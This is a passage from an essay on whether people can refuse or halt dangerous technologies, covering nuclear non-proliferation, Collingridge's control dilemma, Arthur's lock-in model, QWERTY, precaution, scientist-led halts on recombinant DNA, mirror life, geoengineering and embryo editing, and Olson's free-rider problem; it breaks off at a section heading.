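Biological weapons were not decisive for a country that already had nuclear ones, and Japan kept its guns. Sweden comes closest to a counterexample, because it gave up the most powerful weapon in the world even though its likely enemy had it. But Sweden expected others to protect it, so its case does not show that a state will give up an advantage it cannot replace. South Africa gave up finished bombs, which Sweden never had, but it did so around the end of the Cold War, when the threats it had built them against were fading and white rule was ending.

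Barnett and colleagues could therefore accept all of these cases. But if an ally's promise can replace a country's own bomb, they would have to concede that whether a country can do without one depends partly on things people arrange, such as alliances, treaties and the price of reactor fuel. The United States deliberately changed Sweden's incentives. Thorsson's federation could not have done that, but it helped keep the decision open until they had changed.

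The arrangements that keep states from building nuclear weapons can also weaken. SIPRI reports that in 2025 several European states, including Germany, wanted to supplement American nuclear protection with French and British arrangements, and that in May 2026 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended their third review conference in a row without an agreed final document. Sweden has joined NATO, and a SIPRI researcher told DW that its nuclear policy has changed drastically since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Brodén, Jonter and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear arms control, non-proliferation and disarmament in the Nordic region*, also find that Sweden's ambitions for disarmament have shrunk over time. So far these countries are seeking another state's protection rather than building their own bombs. This fits the view that many refusals depend on a substitute, and it suggests that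 some refusals might not last if every substitute looked unreliable.

The record is evidence against the claim that every country able to build a decisive weapon will build it, but it gives much less reason to think that all of them will refuse. Sweden could rely on American nuclear weapons only because the United States had kept them, and the same is true of every country protected by an ally's bombs. Refusals like Sweden's can greatly reduce the danger of a technology that is dangerous mainly when many countries have it. But if one builder is enough to cause a disaster, every capable country would have to refuse, and nine countries have not refused nuclear weapons.

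## Acting before the effects are known

Swedes who debated nuclear weapons in the 1950s knew from Hiroshima what the bomb would do. People who want to refuse a new technology often have no such example. Nobody in the 1880s could have listed the harms of the petrol car, and by the time those harms were clear, millions of people depended on it.

### The control dilemma

The British technology scholar David Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described the dilemma of control. People can change a technology while it is young, but they don't yet know enough about its harmful social consequences to justify doing so. Once those consequences are apparent, control has become "costly and slow".

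Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's main example. In 1908, changing how people designed and used cars would have been easy, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution, leaded petrol or the effects on social life. Today everyone knows about these problems, but changing the car means changing much else that has grown up around it.

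Collingridge wrote that control is difficult and "not rarely impossible", which is a weaker claim than technological determinism. Austrian voters stopped a finished power station from opening in 1978, but the country lost the money it had spent building it. The dilemma also applies less to weapons, which are meant to cause harm, than to products that cause it as a side effect.

### Making mistakes cheap to correct

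Collingridge thought it hopeless to try to resolve the dilemma by forecasting a new technology's effects better, and recommended decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct, in his sense, if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and the mistake does little damage and costs little to undo.

Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that many small units leave more options open than a few large ones. When the cost of correcting a mistake is unknown, the option with the lowest fixed costs is safest, because less money is lost if it fails. Collingridge's warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle.

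Collingridge also noticed that planners can create the need for an inflexible technology. Electricity planners fear a shortage more than a surplus, so they forecast high demand and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers use more electricity because it is plentiful, and the forecast comes true. Collingridge called this the hedging circle, and it works much like Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy.

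His advice suggests that opponents of a technology could demand less than its abandonment. They could ask for one small plant to be built before ten large ones, or for a licence that expires, so that they keep the chance to refuse later.

Collingridge accepted that flexibility costs money. Croy objects that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how common and how serious the mistakes will be, which Collingridge says nobody can know early on. In 1908, for example, nobody could have put a price on monitoring the air for car exhaust. The mistakes may turn out to be trivial, and a less flexible approach may be better when a problem is urgent, as with the search for an AIDS cure.

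Croy is right about this, but his own solution keeps much of Collingridge's advice. He points out that knowledge comes in degrees. The electric car of 1990 was in a sense new, but people could predict its effects far better than they could have predicted the effects of the car in 1908. When people know little, he thinks they should develop several versions of a technology and make sure some are easy to correct. Genus and Stirling add that, for Collingridge, experience of similar decisions could help people avoid big mistakes even before anyone had used the new technology. Collingridge's approach therefore accepts that some prediction is possible, and depends on it.

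Genus and Stirling also point out that Collingridge wanted to include people who are usually left out of technological decisions, but didn't explain how to determine who counts as affected, or how such people could influence far more powerful firms and ministries. A determined minority often lacks this influence, so even if it has the right idea about keeping a technology flexible, it may have no way to get anyone to do it.

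### How a few early choices can become permanent

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), by the economist Brian Arthur, models one reason why change gets harder. Arthur published the model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Users arrive one at a time in random order, and each must choose A or B and keep it. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for example because its makers learn to improve it.

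Consider a user who prefers B. Before counting other users, she values A at *a* and B at *b*, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds *s* to its value. If *n*A people have chosen A and *n*B have chosen B, she gets *a* + *s* × *n*A from A and *b* + *s* × *n*B from B. She therefore chooses A if

*n*A − *n*B > (*b* − *a*)/*s*

If *b* − *a* is 10 and *s* is 2, she switches to A once it leads by more than five users. People who prefer A were going to choose it anyway, so from then on everyone chooses A, its lead keeps growing, and it is locked in. If people who prefer A have an equally strong preference, B is locked in once it leads by more than five.

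Until then, each arrival moves the lead up or down by one at random. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online explanation of the model, treats this as a gambler's random walk between two barriers. With these numbers, if A leads by *x* users, its chance of winning is (*x* + 6)/12, assuming that an indifferent user follows her natural preference. The table below shows what would have happened if three people who chose A had refused it.

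| A's lead | A's chance of winning | If the three had chosen neither | If the three had chosen B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | 58% | 33% |
| 40 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When A leads by four, three refusers who choose B instead of A leave A two behind, and B becomes the favourite. When A leads by 40, the same three only cut its lead to 34, and every new user still chooses A. Reopening the contest would take 18 people switching to B. Each refuser also gives up more as A's lead grows. Someone who naturally prefers A loses 10 by choosing B when the two are level, but 90 when A leads by 40.

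Arthur similarly argued that a government that clearly favours one technology should support it at the outset, because a small subsidy achieves nothing once a rival is locked in.

The model simplifies by assuming that users can't wait, that they ignore what later users will do, and that no firm cuts its prices to catch up. If the benefits of wider use eventually level off, the two technologies can share the market. The model also includes only two technologies, so people who want neither A nor B can change which one wins but can't prevent a winner.

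Early influence doesn't solve Collingridge's problem either. While three people can still change which technology wins, they and everyone else may not know which would do less harm, or even that the choice is about to become permanent. Arthur thought that petrol cars seemed to have gained their decisive advantage over steam between 1896 and 1898. Yet steam was still ahead of petrol in the 1900 census, so anyone counting cars at the time would have thought either could still win.

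### The dispute over the keyboard

The best-known example of lock-in is QWERTY, the standard keyboard layout. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, arrived at it by trial and error while trying to keep the bars that carried his typewriter's letters from jamming. The economic historian Paul David estimates in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rivals were soon selling typewriters without these bars, which didn't need the layout. One alternative, the Ideal keyboard, had a row of ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

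David argues that touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s, used the QWERTY layout from the beginning. Employers wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most employers had. Retraining a typist was expensive, while a manufacturer could change its keyboard cheaply, so manufacturers adopted QWERTY. David concluded that the industry had standardised too early on "the wrong system".

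Paul David's evidence that QWERTY was the wrong standard included US Navy experiments from the 1940s with August Dvorak's patented layout, in which faster typing supposedly repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that Dvorak's layout is better and concluded that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative.

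*Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996) describes the Navy report, in which 14 typists who retrained on Dvorak's keyboard became 75% faster and 18 who retrained on QWERTY became 28% faster. But the report measured the Dvorak group's improvement from its first test to its last, and the QWERTY group's from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four, which made the QWERTY group's improvement look smaller. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his keyboard, reportedly ran the experiment. According to the Independent Institute, a careful government study in 1956 found that QWERTY typists were about as fast as Dvorak typists, or faster.

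In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* (2000), David answers that path dependence, in which a later outcome depends on the order of earlier events, does not have to produce an inefficient result. He is right, and slightly different events in the 1880s might have given the world another keyboard. But if QWERTY is about as good as its rivals, hardly anyone has a reason to leave it, and the case doesn't show refusers that a society can get stuck with a technology it would rather not have.

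Nuclear reactors may be a better example. Cowan (1990) argues that light-water reactors dominate the market, despite being considered inferior to other designs, largely because the US Navy adopted and developed them early for submarines. By the time other designs were ready for civilian use, light water was entrenched. If this is correct, one early customer did much to determine which kind of reactor most of the world built. But the Navy had a great deal of money and was not trying to influence the civilian market.

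### Technological momentum

Arthur's users stay with a technology because it is useful to them. The historian Thomas Hughes studied large systems, such as electricity networks, that many people also have a stake in preserving. Investors want their money back, engineers have built careers on the system, and officials have written rules to fit it. Hughes called the result technological momentum. In a 1994 essay, he argued that society shapes a young system more than the system shapes society, but that the balance reverses as the system grows.

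One of his cases is the German chemical firm BASF, which built large plants before and during the First World War to make ammonia under high pressure. After the war it had equipment and specialists in need of work, so it used the same methods to make methanol and then petrol from coal. The petrol was too expensive to compete with imports. In 1933 IG Farben, which BASF had become part of, signed a contract with the Nazi government that guaranteed a price for the petrol.

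*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review essay on Collingridge, gives a similar reason why control comes too late. By the time people understand the risks, groups with an interest in the technology have formed and obstruct any change. Momentum is therefore a different obstacle from the one in Arthur's model. Users locked in to a worse product might all be glad to switch together, but an industry will campaign against a switch that would ruin it.

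Hughes didn't think momentum was irresistible. American car makers turned from large cars to smaller and cleaner ones after the oil embargo of 1973, when petrol prices rose, buyers chose imported compacts and environmentalists helped win new laws. The change required pressure on several parts of the system at once, and the environmentalists could not have raised the price of oil themselves.

### When waiting is worth more than acting

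If acting early means acting in ignorance, it may be best to wait and learn. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". It is greatest when only one of the alternatives can be undone.

As an invented example, suppose a society can build a technology that has a 50% chance of being harmless, with a benefit of 100 points, and a 50% chance of being harmful, with a loss of 60. Once built, it cannot be removed. Ten years of research would show whether it is harmful, but the delay would reduce the benefit by 20 points.

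| | If harmless | If harmful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build now, permanently | 100 | −60 | 20 |
| Wait, then build only if harmless | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| Build now in a removable form | 100 | −10 | 45 |

Building now is better than never building, but waiting is better still, because a society that waits can build later and building cannot be undone. In the last row, people can remove the technology once they discover the harm, for a total loss of 10 points, so there is no reason to wait.

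The example also puts a value on Collingridge's flexibility. A removable version is worth 25 points more than a permanent one but only 5 more than waiting, so a society that can wait should give up at most 5 points to make the technology removable. Croy could fairly reply that the calculation depends on probabilities nobody has for a new technology.

The society would do better to build at once if the delay reduced the benefit by more than 60 points. Waiting would also be worse if the society learned nothing new in the ten years, because it would then face the same gamble for a smaller benefit, and the average would drop to 10.

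Many harms may not appear until a technology is in wide use, which is awkward for refusers. A halt that also forbids small trials could leave people knowing no more at the end than they did at the start. A moratorium, such as those biologists have called on risky experiments, makes more sense if people use the time to answer a specific question.

### The case for precaution and the reply

The best-known statement of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference on the environment in 1992. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, it says, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. Stronger versions require developers to show that a technology is safe before they use it. The reasoning behind them runs roughly as follows:

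1. Some technologies could do serious harm that nobody can undo.
2. Conclusive evidence of the harm may come too late to prevent it.
3. A society that refuses a technology can still adopt it later.
4. So it should refuse until it has good evidence that the technology is safe.

The argument is strongest when the possible harm is enormous. If the harmful outcome in the example were a loss of 6,000 points instead of 60, building now would average −2,950 points, and waiting would still be worth 40.

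The third step is the weak one. Someone who dies while a drug is awaiting approval can't benefit from it later. Arthur's model also applies to refusal, because holding back one technology may help a worse one become locked in. Countries that gave up nuclear power, for instance, often burned more coal and gas than they otherwise would have.

People may never notice these losses. Those injured by a drug can complain, sue and talk to journalists, but those whom a rejected drug would have cured usually don't know that it would have worked. AI Impacts could estimate, very roughly, how many deaths Covid challenge trials might have prevented, but only because the vaccines eventually arrived. Collingridge defines a decision as easy to correct only if people can quickly discover that it was a mistake. Many refusals are therefore hard to correct, even if the laws that imposed them would be simple to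 repeal.

Rather than rely on precaution, Collingridge proposed "Intelligent Trial and Error", in which many separate decision-makers try flexible designs and make changes small enough to manage. The encyclopedia article *Collingridge dilemma* distinguishes this approach from the precautionary principle, which critics call ill-defined and biased. Trial and error works well for mistakes that a society can survive, but it gives little protection against a technology whose first serious failure would destroy that society. For such technologies, the advocates of precaution have the better argument.

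Even then, people on both sides can often point to a possible catastrophe. Research on dangerous viruses might cause a pandemic, but it might also produce the vaccine that stops one. A rule to avoid the worst possible outcome doesn't help if both building and refusing could lead to it, so people have to go back to estimating which choice is more likely to do so.

A small group has more influence if it acts early, but it is also more likely to be wrong. It can limit the damage of being wrong by asking for a halt that ends on a set date or when specified tests are complete, and by allowing those tests to go ahead. Others can also accept such a halt more easily, since they give up less if the group's fears turn out to be unfounded.

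## Halts called by scientists

Before a technology leaves the laboratory, a few dozen specialists may be the only people able to develop it. They read the same journals, compete for the same grants and mostly know one another, so they can agree to stop far more easily than an industry can. Biologists and climate scientists have tried to hold back their own fields at least four times, with very different results.

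### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from different organisms and join the pieces. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with DNA from a virus that causes tumours in some animals. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that a colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that the tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in laboratory dishes and in the human gut. Berg could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he put off further experiments.

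By the summer of 1973 other researchers, including Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where it worked. Scientists who heard about this at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and its president asked Berg for help.

Berg and ten others replied in July 1974 with a public letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. For animal DNA in general, they asked only that researchers weigh their plans carefully. They wanted the halt to last until someone had evaluated the hazards or found a way to contain them. They admitted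 that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk".

Nobody could punish a scientist who ignored the letter, and many scientists protested against it, but according to the National Library of Medicine everyone complied. It helped that Cohen and Boyer had signed, because they were giving up experiments that they were best placed to do.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists (134 according to Time's *Doomsday*) met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with some lawyers and 16 journalists. Most of them agreed that the work should resume under strict rules, which ended the full halt after about seven months. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research in the United States, issued guidelines in July 1976. These matched each kind of experiment to a level of physical containment, from ordinary good practice up to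 airlocks and showers. Many experiments also required weakened bacteria, of which about one in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. Anyone who broke the rules risked losing their grant. The guidelines allowed for changes as experience grew, and within a few years researchers found that the dangers were minimal.

The result was therefore a short delay followed by limits, which is roughly what the signers had asked for. They had asked for a halt to only two types of experiment and a meeting within a year to review the question. The field also had very little money in it yet. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and if a halt had come after that, he would have lost a business as well as some experiments.

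Critics have mainly objected to who made the decision and which questions they left out. The organisers limited Asilomar to laboratory safety and set aside biological weapons and the genetic modification of people. Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut, who study the politics of science, have argued that this turned a broad public question into a technical one that only the scientists could answer. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium, and so had made public policy in private.

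The public did get a say in one place, Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT. In 1976 the city council halted the riskier experiments for several months while a panel of residents studied them. The panel recommended going ahead with some extra safeguards, and the council passed an ordinance in 1977. The National Library of Medicine says that none of the legal controls proposed at the time became law, but this one did. The residents reached much the same answer as the scientists, so keeping the public out probably made little difference to safety. But both groups considered the same narrow question, and neither decided whether anyone should one day use the technique on human embryos. That argument returned forty years later.

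### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each. Proteins are made of left-handed building blocks, and DNA of right-handed ones. A mirror organism would have all of these reversed. Nobody has made one, and existing life could not evolve into one, because all the molecules would have to reverse at once.

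Biologists at first liked the idea of mirror microbes, which they hoped could make long-lasting drugs. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells, went to a workshop on the subject in 2019 and recalls in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that everybody there "thought this was cool". Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports that Katarzyna Adamala, another synthetic biologist, had worked towards making mirror cells.

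In December 2024 both of them, with 36 colleagues, published a warning in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). It argues that immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might barely respond to mirror bacteria. Viruses and many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would also struggle to attack them. Some common bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness, so their mirror versions could probably grow outside a laboratory. In the worst case, an invasive species would infect and kill a large share of plants and animals, including people. Designers could make the bacteria depend on a chemical not found in nature, but the bacteria could evolve to live without it, or another laboratory could remove the safeguard. The benefits are small by comparison, because chemists can make useful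 mirror molecules without making a mirror organism.

"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" recommends that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence shows they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders not fund attempts to do so. It would also bar anyone from producing a complete mirror genome or a complete set of mirror proteins, but would not restrict research on individual mirror molecules. The paper asks scientists to give up one goal indefinitely, whereas Berg's group had asked for a pause.

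Adamala and colleagues are acting unusually early. They thought the ability to create mirror life was at least a decade away, and two of them, writing for Think Global Health, give a range of 10 to 30 years. At this early stage of the control dilemma, stopping is easy but the harm is hard to prove. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* acknowledges that scientists could confirm some of the fears only by creating the organism.

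Many researchers have accepted the warning. By April 2025, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a call for governance to prevent mirror life. The scientists who issued the warning had asked colleagues to look for mistakes in their analysis, and one of the group said nobody had found an error that removed the danger. But support for a ban is weaker. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) reports a workshop poll in which 27% wanted to prohibit research aimed at mirror organisms at this stage, 31% were against and 42% were unsure. No respondent thought creating mirror life was risk-free, and 80% thought governments should already be considering the subject.

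So far, funding is the main means of enforcement, as it was in 1976. Several American funders have said they won't support the work, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued in July 2026, ends federal funding for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, and a footnote extends this to the creation of mirror organisms. Violators can lose their grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. The policy is due to take effect in mid-November, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

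The footnote is a victory that may not last, and it covers only federal money. It is part of a much wider ban that the American Society for Microbiology opposes, and a later administration could replace the whole policy, as this one replaced a policy from 2024. Universities that receive some federal money must report similar work that others pay for, but the policy only encourages private laboratories with no federal funding to follow the rules.

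International bodies have been slower to act. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* calls for a global forum to agree on clear red lines, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a worldwide moratorium. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests starting with a code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders. Experts met again in Singapore in late September 2026. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the American policy, notes that no government has yet passed a law against mirror-life research.

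The halt has held for almost two years, but this proves little because nobody could have built a mirror bacterium in that time. It will be tested more as the work gets easier. The Straits Times describes a synthetic cell called SpudCell, which researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled from non-living chemicals in 2026. It can grow, copy its genome and divide for a few generations. SpudCell isn't a mirror organism, but the same methods might one day help to build one. Scientists still disagree about how early in the research to stop, since the early steps also lead to useful medicines.

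### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space, most likely by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. Large volcanic eruptions do this naturally. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a retitled version of Korzekwa's essay, estimates that solar geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost $1 billion to $10 billion. These figures are rough, but if the cost is even close, many countries could afford to do it alone.

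For decades most climate scientists avoided the subject of solar geoengineering. Nobody launched this halt, and it had no signatories or planned end date. Researchers feared that if people heard of a cheap way to cool the planet, they would make less effort to cut emissions. Anyone who worked on it also risked the disapproval of colleagues who would later review their papers and grant applications. AI Impacts dates the first proposal to 1974 and the end of the taboo to 2006, which would make this by far the longest of the four halts.

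Paul Crutzen broke scientists' informal halt on research into artificially cooling the planet. In an essay in the journal Climatic Change, he argued that efforts to cut emissions had been so unsuccessful that scientists should study injecting sulphur into the stratosphere, though he still hoped it would never be needed. Crutzen had shared a Nobel Prize for explaining how chemicals destroy the ozone layer, so nobody could easily call him a crank or an apologist for oil companies. Some scientists opposed publication even after the essay had passed peer review.

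AI Impacts reports that the number of papers on geoengineering then rose more than twentyfold within two years. (It says that the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, but Crutzen was the essay's author, not the journal's editor.) It cites a 2014 study by Paul Oldham and colleagues, but does not give the yearly counts behind the ratio. Oldham and colleagues found only 193 publications on solar geoengineering between 1971 and 2013, out of 825 on climate engineering of all kinds. That is an average of fewer than five a year, so a jump from one paper to 21 would produce the reported increase. The taboo clearly weakened, but "twentyfold" makes a very small field sound larger than it was. Crutzen's essay was also not the only cause, since emissions were rising and other scientists had their own reasons to return to the subject.

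Doing an experiment outdoors was still much harder than publishing a paper. Researchers at Harvard planned one called SCoPEx, in which a balloon would release up to two kilograms of chalk-like dust about 20 kilometres up and measure how it behaved. They first wanted to test the balloon and its equipment, without releasing any dust, from a space centre near Kiruna in northern Sweden in June 2021.

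In February, the Saami Council, which represents the indigenous Sámi people of northern Europe, and Swedish environmental groups objected. They pointed out that nobody had consulted the Sámi, and argued that the technology carried catastrophic risks and would distract from cutting emissions. At the end of March, Harvard's own advisory committee recommended postponing the flight until the team had consulted people in Sweden, and the Swedish Space Corporation cancelled it. Harvard ended the project in 2024 without having released any dust.

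The balloon posed almost no danger to anyone, and the objectors were mainly worried about where the research might lead. They succeeded partly because the flight needed a launch site, and the company that ran it had little to gain from a fight with its neighbours. Most climate scientists had not asked for the cancellation, but their lukewarm attitude to the research made it easier. AI Impacts suspects that the opponents would have had a harder time if the climate science community had officially supported the research.

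AI Impacts also notes that the opponents' safety argument is circular. They say nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, but there is little evidence on its safety because they have stopped even small experiments. This is a fair criticism of anyone who wants to decide the matter on safety, but it has less force against people who would object to a few governments or companies controlling the world's temperature even if the method worked perfectly.

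Others have not waited for scientists to agree. In 2022 an American entrepreneur released balloons in Mexico carrying small amounts of sulphur dioxide, apparently without asking permission, then started a company, Make Sunsets, to sell "cooling credits". The Mexican government responded by announcing a ban on such experiments. In 2025 a British government agency agreed to fund several small outdoor trials, though with public consultation first.

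### Heritable genome editing

Changes to a human embryo's genes affect every cell of the person it becomes and can pass to that person's children. By 2015 the gene-editing tool CRISPR had made such changes look feasible. That spring, five authors writing in Nature asked scientists to stop modifying human embryos even for research, while a group of 18 in Science discouraged only attempts to make gene-edited babies. Berg and David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, were among the 18. At the end of the year, the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to make such babies until the safety problems were solved and there was broad agreement in society.

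None of these statements was binding. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a little-known researcher in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Several American scientists had known about his plans but had not made them public. Other researchers condemned him almost at once, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos.

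In 2019 Berg joined another appeal, in which 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries asked governments to agree to a moratorium on creating gene-edited babies for perhaps five years. In May 2025 three organisations that represent researchers and companies in cell and gene therapy asked for a ten-year moratorium. Most of their members treat patients without changing the genes those patients pass on, so they had an interest in keeping a scandal over babies from damaging their own field. That interest helps to explain why an industry would support a ban, though it doesn't make the arguments for one wrong.

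Laws have done much to enforce the halt on gene-edited babies. Hunt (2026), in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, says that 70 countries have laws based on the view that the technique is too dangerous. In the United States, Congress has used budget legislation to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials. Nobody else has announced a birth from an edited embryo since He Jiankui's experiment, which also led to a third child.

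The scientific objections are getting weaker, though. The original CRISPR method cuts both strands of the DNA, and in embryos this sometimes causes large unintended changes or even the loss of a whole chromosome. Hunt reports two new studies of base editing, a more precise method that changes a single letter. Amander Clark, a biologist in Los Angeles who was not involved, said that six years earlier she had considered editing embryos "a non-starter", but that it might now become possible as a treatment. Significant obstacles remain. If people justify a halt mainly by the risk to the child, it will lose support as the risk falls, even if they also dislike the idea of parents choosing their children's traits.

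Companies are already preparing for this. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes three start-ups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, that reporters had linked to editing embryos for pregnancy. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out. One of them, Cathy Tie, started another company, Origin Genomics, which wants to prove that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*).

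The people promoting the technology are a small, committed group too. Undark describes a meeting of around 100 people in Berkeley, California, where the organisers wanted investors to talk to companies and scientists to talk to entrepreneurs. Some attendees hoped to make people smarter and stronger as well as healthier. Anyone who wants to advance a field can use the same methods that let a few scientists hold it back.

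### What a respected name can start and undo

A few scientists can have a large influence early on, partly because they may include many of the people able to do the work. Their refusal then stops it directly, as Cohen's and Boyer's did. Others also follow their lead. AI Impacts notes that policymakers and the public tend to defer to what they take to be the official view of scientists, and that in a small field a few prestigious people largely determine that view. Young researchers need these people's approval for jobs, grants and publication, so their distaste, once expressed, can work almost as well as a rule. Scientists are also more convincing when they give up something of their own. Adamala had wanted to make a mirror cell herself, and she would have been easier to ignore if she hadn't.

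But the same deference also helps any scientist of equal standing who disagrees. Other scientists stayed away from geoengineering partly because working on it could damage their reputations. Crutzen's reputation could survive it, and once he had written about the subject, younger researchers could cite him and write about it too. He didn't need to persuade most of the field that they had been wrong.

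He Jiankui had no such standing, and his experiment had nearly the opposite effect. His colleagues could condemn him without dividing the field, and governments tightened their rules. The comparison is imperfect because Crutzen only proposed research, while He experimented on children in secret. A Nobel laureate who had done the same would also have faced outrage. But a laureate who argued openly for editing embryos to prevent a fatal disease would probably weaken the norm more than He did.

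Informal taboos are therefore unlikely to last for ever. Suppose ten people in a field have enough standing to break one, and each independently has a 1% chance of doing so in any year. The chance that at least one of them breaks it within 32 years, the time between the first geoengineering proposal and Crutzen's essay, is about 96%. As with the unilateralist's curse, whoever most favours going ahead makes the decision. Such people are not always wrong. Crutzen may well have been right that scientists should know more about geoengineering before a desperate government tries it.

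Scientists who want a halt to outlast their own agreement can push for written rules while they still have influence. The NIH guidelines didn't depend on Berg's reputation, and a famous biologist who changed their mind about edited babies would still be bound by the law in 70 countries. Geoengineering had no comparable rule in 2006. But rules also have gaps. The threat of losing a grant worked well in 1976 because the government paid for most of the research, but it has little effect on a start-up with private investors.

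It also matters whether a field can recover when someone defects. Biologists could condemn He and strengthen their rules afterwards, and an essay on geoengineering released nothing into the air. If Adamala and colleagues are right, an escaped mirror bacterium could not be recalled. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, which summarises a report by the research organisation RAND, warns that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. It adds that someone might go ahead because they reject the warnings, think they can control the risk or want a weapon. Such a person wouldn't need anyone's respect, so the report recommends that the United States work with China and other scientific powers on joint restraint now, while no country has a mirror organism to give up.

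## Whether one person's refusal makes a difference

When Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer put off their experiments in 1974, a good part of their small field stopped with them. By contrast, an engineer who turns down a job at a large firm, or a shopper who doesn't buy a product, is one of thousands or millions. Both may think the technology is harmful and still wonder what their own refusal would achieve.

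### Olson's free riders

The standard economic account of this problem is Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson argued that self-interested people in a large group will not act in their common interest unless somebody forces them to or gives them a private reward. Ostrom writes in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* that this soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis". The reasoning is that a person contributes only if her own effect on the shared good is worth more to her than what she gives up by contributing.

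Suppose that each person who refuses a product gives up 100 euros' worth of convenience and spares the community 500 euros' worth of harm, which would have been spread evenly among its members. In a hamlet of four people, the refuser's share of the benefit is 125 euros, so she gains 25 euros overall. In a town of 1,000, her share is 50 cents, so she loses 99.50 euros. If everyone in the town refused, each resident would give up 100 euros and receive 500. But whatever the others do, each resident is 99.50 euros better off not refusing. Someone who benefits from other people's refusal without giving up anything is called a free rider.

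With these numbers, refusal is worthwhile only in groups of fewer than five. Small groups also find it easier to cooperate, as David Hume explained in an eighteenth-century passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*. Two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow because each can see that the project will fail if he drops out. A thousand neighbours will struggle to agree on a plan, and each will look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

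Side benefits can give people a reason to contribute even when the group is large. A trade union, for example, may offer its members cheaper insurance and so gain the support of people who join to get it. In the town of 1,000, a refuser would need a private benefit worth more than 99.50 euros. Her friends' good opinion, or the fear of losing it, might be enough. An Amish farmer who bought a car would risk his place in the community, which is probably worth far more to him than the car.

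Real groups don't always behave as Olson's theory predicts. Oliver's *Paradox of Group Size* defends empirical findings that larger groups often act more, since they have more resources and more potential contributors. A campaign against a power station costs about the same whether it protects ten thousand people or ten million, and the larger population is more likely to include a few who care enough to pay for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a subgroup may gain by acting alone, but that it would harm itself if it stopped in order to punish the free riders.

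Olson thought that even an altruist would see no point in an effort too small to have a noticeable effect, so his argument also applies to the many refusers who aren't acting for their own benefit.

### The inefficacy argument

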